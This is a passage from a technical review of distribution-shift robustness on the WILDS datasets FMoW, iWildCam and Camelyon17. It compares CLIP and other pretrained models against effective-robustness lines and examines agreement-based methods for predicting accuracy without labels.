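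Miller and colleagues suggest that CLIP's web images contain far more pictures of the objects in CIFAR-10 than pictures useful for classifying satellite images. This is plausible, and it would also explain why ImageNet weights don't lift models above the FMoW line. But both results also fit the simpler possibility that broad pretraining on any kind of image does little to help when the test images come from different years. Testing a CLIP-style model trained on captioned satellite images would help distinguish the two explanations. If its probe were also on the line, a lack of satellite images in CLIP's training data could not fully explain why CLIP's probe is there.

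Cohen-Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that a fully fine-tuned CLIP network rose above an FMoW line. This disagreement is odd because fine-tuning usually removes effective robustness, so the probe would be expected to sit higher. The probe may have had an advantage too small to distinguish from the scatter. The studies also used different baselines, one with 100 networks of a single design and the other with a wide range of models. Plotting a probe and a fine-tuned version of the same CLIP network against one baseline would show whether the method of adaptation matters.

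### Higher OOD scores from other pretrained networks

Pretrained models with high OOD scores on WILDS are much easier to find than ones known to be above the line. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*, fine-tuned seven networks on all three datasets. Some were pretrained on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, and others on ImageNet-21k, which has 14.2 million images in 21,841 classes.

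Three of the networks were *self-supervised*, meaning they learned from images without labels. Two used MoCo, a contrastive method for learning general visual features. The third used MAE, which hides patches of an image and trains the network to fill them in.

The table gives OOD scores in percent for ordinary fine-tuning with data augmentation, averaged over five runs. "ViT" refers to the ViT-B/16 vision transformer.

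| Pretraining | Network | FMoW, worst region | FMoW, average | iWildCam, macro F1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | ResNet-50 | 34.9 | 52.3 | 32.2 | 85.5 |
| ImageNet-21k labels | ResNet-50 | 37.2 | 55.1 | 40.9 | 93.7 |
| ImageNet labels | ViT | 34.5 | 56.4 | 38.9 | 90.1 |
| ImageNet-21k labels | ViT | 37.9 | 59.2 | 39.0 | 93.9 |
| ImageNet, MoCo | ResNet-50 | 36.4 | 53.8 | 34.5 | 90.9 |
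| ImageNet, MoCo | ViT | 36.2 | 55.8 | 34.0 | 89.9 |
| ImageNet, MAE | ViT | 39.1 | 58.1 | 28.4 | 93.7 |

We can't compute effective robustness from these scores because they come without ID scores or a baseline line. For FMoW, though, we can calculate the ID accuracy that would put each network on the line of Baek and colleagues. The network with the lowest average accuracy, 52.3%, would be on the line if its ID accuracy were 59.2%. The network with the highest, 59.2%, would be on it if its ID accuracy were 66.1%. An ID accuracy gain of about 7 points would therefore explain the whole difference between them, with no change in robustness. The stronger network would be more robust only if its ID accuracy gain were smaller than that.

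The choice of pretraining matters for performance. On iWildCam, the scores in the table range from 28.4 to 40.9. Changing the training algorithm produced much smaller gains. CORAL, the best of the algorithms tested on this dataset, raised the average over the seven networks only from 35.4 to 37.0.

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet raised the ResNet-50's iWildCam score by 8.7 points but the vision transformer's by only 0.1. ImageNet-21k has finer classes as well as more images, so the ResNet's gain isn't necessarily due to the extra images.

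MAE had the best worst-region accuracy on FMoW and did about as well as any network on Camelyon17, but it was the worst on iWildCam. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the content of the images. Satellite images and tissue patches have detail everywhere and no dominant object, which suits a method that reconstructs patches. Recognising an animal may depend more on object categories learned from labels. This explanation would apply to accuracy on familiar images as much as on new ones, so it gives no reason to expect MAE to be above the FMoW line or below the iWildCam line.

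### CLIP on iWildCam without fine-tuning

*Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2023) reports the ID scores, OOD scores and fitted line missing from the previous comparison. Singh and colleagues trained models on subsets of iWildCam as well as on the full training set to study what happens when there are few labelled images.

Their baseline consists of ten networks pretrained on ImageNet, each trained on five amounts of iWildCam data. On the small subsets they kept the features frozen and trained only a classifier, and on the full set they fine-tuned all the weights. The resulting line has an R² of 0.96:

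logit(OOD accuracy) = 0.850 · logit(ID accuracy) − 0.496

This line differs from the one Miller and colleagues drew. The baseline networks all started from ImageNet weights, which improve performance on iWildCam, so a model on this line may still be more robust than one trained from scratch. The score is the average accuracy per class, which weights rare and common species equally but, unlike macro F1, doesn't separately penalize false positives. The OOD photos come from the WILDS validation cameras, not the test cameras.

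The next table compares vision transformers of the same size. The scores are averages over training sets of 1,370, 12,973 and 25,931 photos, except for zero-shot CLIP, which needs no training on the task. DINO and MSN are self-supervised methods that train a network to give matching outputs for different views of one image. The last column is the height above the line, calculated from the scores in the table, so it is approximate for the averaged rows.

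| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Height above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 9.7 | 16.8 | +8.5 |
| ImageNet-21k labels, frozen features | 16.8 | 16.9 | +3.4 |
| ImageNet labels, frozen features | 22.3 | 18.6 | +1.2 |
| CLIP, frozen features | 23.8 | 19.1 | +0.7 |
| MSN, frozen features | 24.8 | 19.7 | +0.5 |
| DINO, frozen features | 27.4 | 19.8 | −1.2 |

Zero-shot CLIP is the furthest above the line but has the lowest OOD accuracy. An MSN network fine-tuned on the full training set reaches 40.0% on the same new cameras, 23 points more than zero-shot CLIP, so it is the better choice for identifying animals despite its lower effective robustness.

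Zero-shot CLIP's height above the line is also hard to interpret. It does better on the OOD cameras than on the in-distribution ones, although it trained on neither. The OOD photos must therefore be easier for it for some other reason, perhaps because they show different species. The baseline networks also have an advantage on the in-distribution cameras that zero-shot CLIP lacks, a bias that Shi and colleagues described for ImageNet.

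On iWildCam, CLIP with frozen features and a trained classifier is only 0.7 points above the line. Baseline models at that accuracy typically scatter by about 1.9 points, so CLIP is effectively on the line. This resembles the probe result on FMoW, except that the iWildCam baseline already includes the benefit of ImageNet pretraining.

In the table, height above the line falls steadily as ID accuracy rises. Across the six rows, ID accuracy varies by almost 18 points and OOD accuracy by only 3. The line is steeper because it mostly follows the amount of training data, and adding data raises both scores. When the amount of data is fixed and only the pretraining changes, a network with higher ID accuracy seems to gain little on new cameras. Six averages can't establish this, but they suggest that a single line may not describe both kinds of change. If it doesn't, we can learn little about a particular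 pretrained model from a small height above the line.

### Does fine-tuning keep the advantage?

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Andreassen and colleagues saw effective robustness rise and then fade during fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues found that networks trained only on ImageNet pictures of the ten CIFAR-10 classes were above the line, but closer to it than ImageNet networks used zero-shot.

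On iWildCam, Ramanujan and colleagues saw no such decline in ImageNet networks. For CLIP, the result there depends on the fine-tuning method.

The methods that Singh and colleagues tested include LP-FT, which Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues introduced in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022). LP-FT trains a linear probe, then fine-tunes the whole network from there. Ordinary fine-tuning usually starts with a random final layer, whose early errors can change the pretrained features before the layer has learned anything useful. Starting from a trained probe should reduce that damage.

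Another method, WiSE-FT, comes from *Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models* (2022) by Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues. It fine-tunes CLIP and then averages the new weights with the original ones:

θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

Here θ₀ and θ₁ are the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models, and α sets the mixture, from the zero-shot model at α = 0 to the fine-tuned model at α = 1. The average is a single network, so it takes no longer to run than either model. On iWildCam, Singh and colleagues used α = 0.5 throughout.

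The table gives ID and OOD accuracy in percent, averaged over two runs, with the height above the line worked out from those averages.

| Training photos | LP-FT, ID / OOD | LP-FT, height | WiSE-FT, ID / OOD | WiSE-FT, height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,370 | 19.9 / 19.9 | +4.2 | 19.8 / 22.9 | +7.2 |
| 12,973 | 32.6 / 23.9 | −0.8 | 31.8 / 31.6 | +7.5 |
| 25,931 | 37.1 / 29.8 | +1.8 | 41.7 / 35.4 | +4.0 |
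| 129,809 (all) | 49.9 / 33.9 | −3.8 | 53.2 / 44.9 | +4.5 |

CLIP's advantage fades under LP-FT. The network is 4 points above the line when trained on 1,370 photos and almost 4 points below it when trained on the full training set. OOD accuracy still rises from 19.9% to 33.9%, so the network with the lowest effective robustness is also the most accurate of the four on photos from new cameras. Using more photos also meant more training steps, since the number of passes through the data stayed in a similar range, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the extra data or the longer training is responsible.

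Averaging the weights preserves much more of the advantage. In the second row, with 12,973 photos, the two methods have nearly the same ID accuracy, but WiSE-FT is 7.6 points more accurate on new cameras, so this comparison doesn't depend on the line. With the full training set, WiSE-FT is more accurate on both tests.

The gain can't come from mixing good answers with bad ones, as in the coin-flip example near the start. Taking half of the answers from zero-shot CLIP and half from the LP-FT network trained on all the photos would give 29.8% accuracy on familiar cameras and 25.4% on new ones. The WiSE-FT network reaches 53.2% and 44.9%. Its fine-tuned half differs from the LP-FT network because it starts from a classifier that Singh and colleagues built from class names, but that probably doesn't explain a 20-point gap.

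The evidence that WiSE-FT lifts CLIP above the line is convincing for small training sets, but the result for the full set needs more runs. The distances of the baseline models from the line have a standard deviation of 0.128 on the logit scale. WiSE-FT is 3.7 standard deviations above the line with 1,370 training photos and 2.9 with 12,973, but only about 1.4 with the two larger training sets. Singh and colleagues call an improvement significant if the model is more than one standard deviation above the line and also beats their reference network, a fine-tuned MSN, on OOD data. If the distances follow a normal distribution, about one in six ordinary models would pass the first part of that test.

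The baseline also isn't ideal for the small training sets, because its models there are classifiers trained on frozen features, whereas LP-FT and WiSE-FT change all the weights. Part of CLIP's height above the line could come from the training method rather than from CLIP.

We can check this by looking at the same methods on networks pretrained on ImageNet. With the full training set, WiSE-FT left an MSN network 3.8 points below the line and a DINO network 1.9 points above it, and lowered the OOD accuracy of both by more than 5 points. With little data the results were mixed. So averaging weights does not reliably improve robustness on iWildCam. The comparison is imperfect because MSN and DINO can't classify zero-shot, so Singh and colleagues had to average the weights of a linear probe and an LP-FT network instead.

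They also tried Model Soups, which averages several CLIP networks fine-tuned with different settings and includes a network only if it improves ID accuracy. With the full training set, this gave 42.4% ID and 35.1% OOD, 3.2 points above the line. But a fine-tuned MSN network is almost 5 points more accurate on the new cameras. As with zero-shot CLIP, the averaged model is above the line mostly because its ID accuracy is low.

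Even with WiSE-FT, CLIP does only modestly better on iWildCam than a good ImageNet network. With the full training set, CLIP with WiSE-FT reaches 44.9% on the new cameras, and a fine-tuned DINO network reaches 43.0%. CLIP's advantage is much larger on the ImageNet variants, where Singh and colleagues list the same CLIP method at 22 points above the line and 16 points more accurate than MSN.

Why averaging works with CLIP is less clear. It probably works because the averaged network keeps some of CLIP's original features, which were learned without the training cameras' backgrounds, and combines them with what the fine-tuned network learned about the species. A direct test would be to measure how much each network relies on backgrounds, for instance by pasting the same animal into scenes from different cameras.

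### CLIP on Camelyon17

On Camelyon17, CLIP can be very accurate at a new hospital, but its height above a line is uninformative. The fit by Singh and colleagues shows why:

logit(OOD accuracy) = 0.325 · logit(ID accuracy) + 0.665

The line's R² is only 0.50, although all the baseline models start from ImageNet features. For a model with 50% ID accuracy, the line predicts 66% at the new hospital. A coin flip gets 50% at both the old and new hospitals, so its effective robustness would be −16 points. Zero-shot CLIP, which is close to a coin flip on this task, gets −14.6. Because the line is wrong for models near chance, this score doesn't measure how CLIP responds to a change of hospital. Singh and colleagues recommend looking at the gain in OOD accuracy on this dataset instead.

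*Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) trained a linear probe on the features of a CLIP vision transformer and tested it at the standard test hospital. The table also lists scores from Singh and colleagues, but they used the fourth hospital, which WILDS reserves for validation, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

| Model | Training patches | New hospital | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
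|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | none | validation | 50.5 | 51.6 |
| CLIP, frozen features | 3,000 to 30,000 | validation | 84.9 | 77.3 |
| DINO, frozen features | 3,000 to 30,000 | validation | 86.9 | 84.3 |
| CLIP, LP-FT | all | validation | 99.2 | 87.7 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned (α = 1) | all | validation | 99.5 | 94.4 |
| CLIP, WiSE-FT with α = 0.5 | all | validation | 75.7 | 70.6 |
| CLIP, linear probe | all | test | 98.2 | 92.9 |
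| Copy of CLIP's features, linear probe | all | test | 98.3 | 89.8 |

With all the training patches, CLIP's frozen features give 92.9% accuracy at the test hospital. This is far above the 70.3% of the default network, which Koh and colleagues trained from scratch, and close to the 93.9% that Hong reached with colour augmentation and no pretraining. The result is not special to CLIP, since the MAE network and both ImageNet-21k networks of Liu and colleagues reach almost 94% at the same hospital.

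Zhang and colleagues compared the probe with WILDS leaderboard entries that used neither extra pretraining nor specially designed augmentation. The comparison shows that CLIP's features are useful at the new hospital, but it does not show whether the probe sits above the line.

Averaging weights helped on iWildCam but greatly reduces accuracy on Camelyon17. At α = 0.5, the network's accuracy drops to 75.7% on the training hospitals and 70.6% on the new one. The zero-shot weights contain no useful information about tumours, so averaging with them mostly removes what the network learned in fine-tuning. ID validation patches are enough to avoid this mistake. Singh and colleagues used them to choose α = 1, which is fine-tuning without averaging, so their Camelyon17 results under the name WiSE-FT aren't evidence for averaging.

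The two fine-tuned CLIP networks in the table differ by only 0.3 points in ID accuracy but by 6.7 points at the new hospital. The LP-FT result has a standard deviation of 3.7 points over just two runs, so much of this gap could be luck. In the LP-FT runs with small training sets, ID accuracy fell from 87.6% with 3,000 patches to 76.1% with 30,000. More data of the same kind should not lower accuracy, which suggests that the training settings were poorly suited to some of the subsets. Those runs are therefore weak evidence about CLIP's robustness.

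### What a copy of CLIP's features can do

The last row of the Camelyon17 table comes from an experiment on what makes CLIP's features useful. Zhang and colleagues took a network with the same design as CLIP but random weights, trained it to reproduce CLIP's features on the Camelyon17 training patches, and then trained a linear probe on this copy. The copy trained only on images from the three training hospitals, and it could learn from CLIP only through CLIP's output on those patches.

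The two probes have practically the same ID accuracy, but the copy is 3 points less accurate at the new hospital. The copy still does far better than the default network, so a network can get much of the benefit of CLIP's features from 30 slides if it has the right targets to imitate.

On iWildCam, Zhang and colleagues copied a fine-tuned ImageNet ResNet-50 instead of CLIP. The original's macro F1 was 49.3 ID and 32.5 OOD, while the copy's was 32.3 ID and 13.8 OOD. Because the copy also did much worse on familiar cameras, its low OOD score isn't clear evidence of lost robustness.

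Zhang and colleagues conjecture that broad pretraining keeps irrelevant features, such as image style, but stores them separately from the useful ones, so a linear classifier can ignore them. On PACS, a linear classifier identified image style with 0.06% error from CLIP's features and 1.02% error from those of a ResNet-50 trained on the task. CLIP was also more accurate on the style left out of training, at 91.6% against 76.5%.

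For tissue images, however, the 2025 study of pathology models and medical centre differences showed that a model that can ignore which hospital an image came from does not necessarily do so.

### Did pretraining include the test images?

CLIP's scores on images from new cameras or hospitals would be weaker evidence of robustness if it had trained on those images. Outsiders can't check, because OpenAI's training data is private. Zhang and colleagues cite Mayilvahanan and colleagues to dismiss the possibility that leaked images explain CLIP's robustness. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed near-copies of the ImageNet variants from another web collection, so their results don't cover camera-trap photos or tissue patches.

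CLIP's zero-shot scores give some indirect evidence about whether it trained on these datasets. It classifies Camelyon17 patches at chance and gets under 17% on iWildCam, so it clearly didn't learn the labels in a way that lets it recover them from class names. It could still have trained on some of the images with uninformative captions, which might have improved its features for those images.

An experiment on CIFAR-10 suggests that training on unlabelled copies of test images doesn't necessarily lift a model above the line. Miller and colleagues included a model trained with extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of both CIFAR-10 and its new test sets. The extra images may have included some of the OOD test images, without their correct labels, but the model was still exactly on the line. This is one result on small pictures of everyday objects, so it may not hold for WILDS.

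Overlap with WILDS is a minor concern for the networks pretrained on ImageNet, because ImageNet is public and consists mostly of ordinary photographs. It is a more serious concern for encoders trained on large collections of satellite or tissue images, which may well include public datasets such as FMoW and Camelyon17. Developers should report whether the pretraining data included the test images, or other images from the same slides or places, before such an encoder is credited with robustness on WILDS.

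## Can a line be used to choose models or predict accuracy without new labels?

A line can be used for both when models fall close to it. On FMoW, the model with the best ID score is close to the best on later images, and researchers can estimate its accuracy on those images to within about 1.5 points without labelling any of them. Such estimates are rough on iWildCam, and they are unreliable on Camelyon17 unless the networks first adapt to the new hospital's patches.

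### Choosing a model by its ID score

If OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy along a line, the model with the highest ID accuracy is the best choice for the new data, whatever the slope. This rule is less reliable when two models have similar ID accuracy. Suppose FMoW models typically lie 0.6 points from the line. A model with a one-point lead in ID accuracy would then do worse on later images about one time in eight, while a model with a three-point lead would almost never do worse.

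On Camelyon17, the rule can select a model whose accuracy at the new hospital is near chance, because networks with the same ID accuracy differ so widely there. Teney and colleagues found cases where OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises, and in those cases the rule misses the models with the highest OOD accuracy.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes another way to choose a model when the training data come from several sources. One trains with each source left out in turn, averages the scores on the left-out sources, picks the settings with the best average and retrains on all the training sources. This assumes that the new source resembles the old ones about as much as they resemble each other. Camelyon17 has only three training hospitals, so the average would not be very reliable there. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call choosing with labelled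 images from the test source an "oracle" method, and they don't consider it valid for benchmarks.

### Agreement instead of accuracy

Fitting a line normally takes labelled OOD data, but anyone who has those labels can simply measure a new model's accuracy. To predict accuracy without labels, one has to find the line some other way. Baek and colleagues do it by counting how often models give the same answer, right or wrong:

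1. Run at least three neural networks on the ID test images and on unlabelled OOD images.
2. For each pair of networks, compute the share of images on which they agree, separately for the two sets.
3. Convert these shares to the probit scale and fit a line that predicts OOD agreement from ID agreement.
4. If the pairs lie close to the line, use its slope and intercept to predict each network's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy.

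Here is an invented example with networks A, B and C.

| Pair | ID agreement | OOD agreement | ID probit | OOD probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 70.0% | 60.7% | 0.524 | 0.272 |
| A and C | 75.0% | 65.8% | 0.674 | 0.407 |
| B and C | 80.0% | 71.1% | 0.842 | 0.556 |

The fitted line has slope 0.90 and intercept −0.20. If C has an ID accuracy of 78%, its probit is 0.772, and 0.90 × 0.772 − 0.20 = 0.495. Converting back gives a predicted OOD accuracy of 69.0%.

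Baek and colleagues call this method ALine-S. Their second method, ALine-D, also uses how far each pair is from the line. Let *x* be the probit of a network's ID accuracy, *z* the unknown probit of its OOD accuracy and *a* the slope. Each pair *i*, *j* gives one equation:

(*z*ᵢ + *z*ⱼ)/2 = Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) + *a* · ((*x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ)/2 − Φ⁻¹(ID agreement))

Least squares then finds the values of *z* that best fit all the equations. Suppose there are many more networks, and every pair that includes C is 0.05 below the line while all other pairs are on it. ALine-D then lowers C's probit by 0.10, which reduces its predicted accuracy from 69.0% to 65.4%. C disagrees with the others more than expected on the new images, which suggests that it makes more mistakes there.

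Nobody has proved that the two lines must coincide. If all the networks rely on the same shortcut and it fails on the new data, they may make the same mistakes and so still agree while their accuracy falls. The predicted accuracy would then be too high.

Of the three datasets in the next table, the agreement line is a good substitute only on FMoW. The last two columns give the average error of the predictions in percentage points. The method also works well on RxRx1, where ALine-D's average error was 0.27 points.

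| Dataset | Accuracy line (slope, intercept) | Agreement line (slope, intercept) | R² of agreement line | ALine-S error | ALine-D error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 0.952, −0.163 | 0.954, −0.121 | 0.995 | 1.44 | 1.30 |
| iWildCam | 0.700, −0.037 | 0.411, −0.094 | 0.424 | 6.01 | 4.95 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.373, 0.046 | 0.381, 0.075 | 0.226 | 8.31 | 5.47 |

The default networks of Koh and colleagues can be used to test how well the agreement line predicts the accuracy of single models. For FMoW, the line predicts 54.5% average accuracy on the later images, and the actual accuracy was 53.0%. For iWildCam, it predicts 57.6% at the new cameras, 14 points below the actual 71.6%.

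On Camelyon17 the accuracy and agreement lines nearly coincide, but neither fits most of the points. The agreement line's low R² is a sign of this problem that one can compute without labels. Baek and colleagues found weak agreement trends on exactly the datasets with weak accuracy trends, so one can also use agreement to test whether ID accuracy is a sensible basis for choosing a model.

The method works only with neural networks, whereas accuracy on the line is not limited to them. Agreement between random forests or other classical models often follows a line too, but not the same line as their accuracy. The networks in step 1 can all be checkpoints from a single training run. Using only such checkpoints, Baek and colleagues predicted accuracy with an average error of 2.2 points on a new CIFAR-10 test set and 3.6 points on ImageNet-V2.

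### Agreement between CLIP probes

Linear probes on the same pretrained model can be too similar for this method, because they share frozen features and so may make the same mistakes on new data. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (Saxena et al., 2024) compared three ways to vary linear probes on one CLIP model: starting each from a different random classifier, shuffling the order of the training data, and training each on a different random 10% of the data.

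Only the random starting classifiers gave an agreement line that matched the accuracy line. With shuffled data or subsets, the probes agreed almost as often on OOD data as on ID data, so the agreement line was close to the diagonal and would predict almost no drop in accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the predictions were off by 15% of the true accuracy with random starting classifiers, 37% with shuffled data and 36% with subsets.

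Saxena and colleagues have no theory for this difference. A likely reason is that, as with the pretrained weights described earlier, training barely changes a probe's weights in directions where the training images vary little. Probes that start with different weights therefore still differ in those directions, where new images may vary more, while changing only the order or selection of the data leaves probes alike there. Networks trained from scratch for many epochs diverge enough with any of the three methods, and all three worked for them in a test on CIFAR-10.

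The next table shows prediction errors for CLIP probes with random initializations, as a percentage of the true accuracy. Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), an alternative method, uses one model at a time. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of ID images above it equals the ID accuracy, then uses the share of OOD images above the same threshold as the predicted OOD accuracy.

| Dataset | R² of agreement line | ALine-S | ALine-D | ATC |
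|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | above 0.95 | 7.3% | 14.3% | 12.2% |
| iWildCam | 0.85 | 25.3% | 22.1% | 37.3% |
| Camelyon17 | 0.59 | 6.4% | 10.1% | 6.5% |

The small error on Camelyon17 is misleading because it is relative to accuracy. An error of 6.4% is 5.8 points when accuracy is 90%, but an error of 7.3% is only 2.9 points when accuracy is 40%. Saxena and colleagues left iWildCam and Camelyon17 out of their main comparison because the agreement R² was not above 0.95. They write that ATC is generally much better in such cases, but on these two datasets it was worse or about equal.

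### Adapting to the new images first

*Test-time adaptation* adjusts a trained network to unlabelled images from the new source while it classifies them. One such method, TENT, makes the network's answers more confident by updating its batch normalisation layers, which rescale features by their average and spread. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) found in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* that this also restores missing linear trends. On Camelyon17, TENT raised the R² of the accuracy line from 0.33 to 0.97 and that of the agreement line from 0.15 to 0.97. The average error rate at the new hospital fell from 34% to 14%, and ALine-S's error in predicting accuracy fell from 12.9 percentage points to 2.3.

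Kim and colleagues base their explanation on the Gaussian model, in which a line appears if the shift only rescales the class means and the noise. They compared the features of ordinary and noisy CIFAR-10 images just before the final layer. Adaptation raised the cosine similarity between the two sets' class means from 0.69 to 0.99, and between their covariances from 0.75 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction or shape). They didn't report this measurement for Camelyon17, but a similar effect there would fit the colour explanation. If a hospital's stain shifts many features in the same way for every patch, recomputing the averages on its own patches would remove much of the shift.

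Choosing by ID accuracy then works on Camelyon17 too. Kim and colleagues varied the architecture, learning rate, batch size and number of adaptation steps, one at a time. At the new hospital, the model with the best ID accuracy was never more than 1.4 points less accurate than the best model. In three of the four comparisons, the model with the most confident answers was 33 to 48 points less accurate than the best one. The ID scores came from networks that had also adapted to the ID images, so ID accuracy measured without adaptation may not work as well.

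The benefit is less clear on iWildCam, where the trends became stronger but ALine-D's error stayed between 2.8 and 3.0 points. FMoW's line was tight before adaptation and remained so. Vision transformers usually lack batch normalisation, and the method that Kim and colleagues used for them strengthened the lines less consistently.

### Ten prediction methods compared

*ODP-Bench* ranks models by predicted OOD accuracy and compares this ranking with their ranking by true OOD accuracy. The score is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The table gives this score for five of the ten methods. For each of these datasets, the benchmark has 90 models built from 30 architectures with ImageNet weights.

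| Method | What it uses | FMoW | iWildCam | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | share of confident answers | 0.964 | 0.669 | 0.296 |
| Agreement | agreement between models | 0.859 | 0.508 | −0.637 |
| COT | predicted labels against the ID mix of labels | 0.681 | 0.190 | 0.796 |
| COTT | COT with a threshold | 0.955 | 0.618 | 0.668 |
| Dispersion | separation of the classes' features | 0.678 | 0.273 | 0.747 |

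On iWildCam, no method reached 0.7, the benchmark's threshold for an effective method. On Camelyon17, agreement tended to rank the worse models higher, so using it to choose a model would be worse than choosing at random.

COT probably does well on Camelyon17 because tumour patches make up half of both the training and test sets. A model that finds tumours in 90% of the new patches must be making many mistakes. This reasoning only works if the mix of labels stays the same. On Waterbirds, where the benchmark tests on the hardest group alone, COT's rank correlation was −0.960. COTT's worst result on the WILDS datasets is better than that of the other four methods, but its rank correlation on Waterbirds was −0.883. Without labels, it is hard to know in advance which method suits a new dataset.

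The ten methods do not include plain ID accuracy, which would have been the obvious baseline on FMoW because it predicts OOD accuracy so well there.

### Collapsed models can fake a line

In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on Californian census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then tested them on other states and Puerto Rico. When they turned each person's data into text and trained on a language model's encoding of it, many classifiers gave the same answer for everyone. In one comparison between California and Puerto Rico, 62% did.

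Classifiers that predict the same class for every input all have the same ID accuracy and the same OOD accuracy, so they form a single point on the plot, which can raise R² a lot. For example, if 60 of 100 models are at that point and the other 40 form a cloud in which ID and OOD accuracy are uncorrelated, R² across all 100 is 0.71 when the cloud's centre is three of its standard deviations above the point on both scores. Plotting macro F1 instead of accuracy helped Mattioli and colleagues notice the problem but did not remove the false trend.

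In an agreement plot, two models that collapse to the same class agree on every image in both sets, whatever their accuracy. Adaptation methods can make vision transformers collapse, so one should check for collapse again after adapting. Mattioli and colleagues found that TENT and two other adaptation methods did not strengthen the lines on their data.

### A procedure for a new dataset

1. **Build the ID test set.** Hold out whole slides, days or bursts, because leaked near-copies can hide a real trend. Keep any validation images used for choosing checkpoints separate from it.
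2. **Train the baseline models.** Train a varied set on the task's own data alone, from weak models to strong ones. Remove any that give almost every image the same label, and plot pretrained models separately.
3. **Count the independent units.** These are slides, cameras or places, not images. If the new data come from ten slides of one hospital, a line describes that hospital at best.
4. **Look for a line without labels.** Plot OOD against ID agreement for the neural networks. An R² below 0.95 is a reason not to use the agreement line for predictions. A higher value isn't proof, since networks can share a mistake.
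5. **Label a sample of the new data.** Spread it over as many units as possible. With 200 independent images and an accuracy near 70%, the 95% confidence interval is about 6 points either way, which is enough to expose a prediction that is badly wrong. Images from the same slide or camera give a wider interval.
6. **Report an interval.** With labels from enough units, draw whole units at random with replacement, recompute all the scores and refit the line. Repeat this about 1,000 times and report the middle 95% of the predicted accuracies. For a prediction from agreement, refit the line on random subsets of the models as well.

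A fitted line is unreliable for choosing models or predicting accuracy if the points form a vertical band, bend or slope downward, or if removing a few extreme models makes the trend disappear. It is also unreliable if good models with the same ID accuracy differ widely in OOD accuracy, or if the model of interest has a much higher ID score than any baseline model. In these cases, it is better to measure each candidate's accuracy directly on labelled images from the new source.
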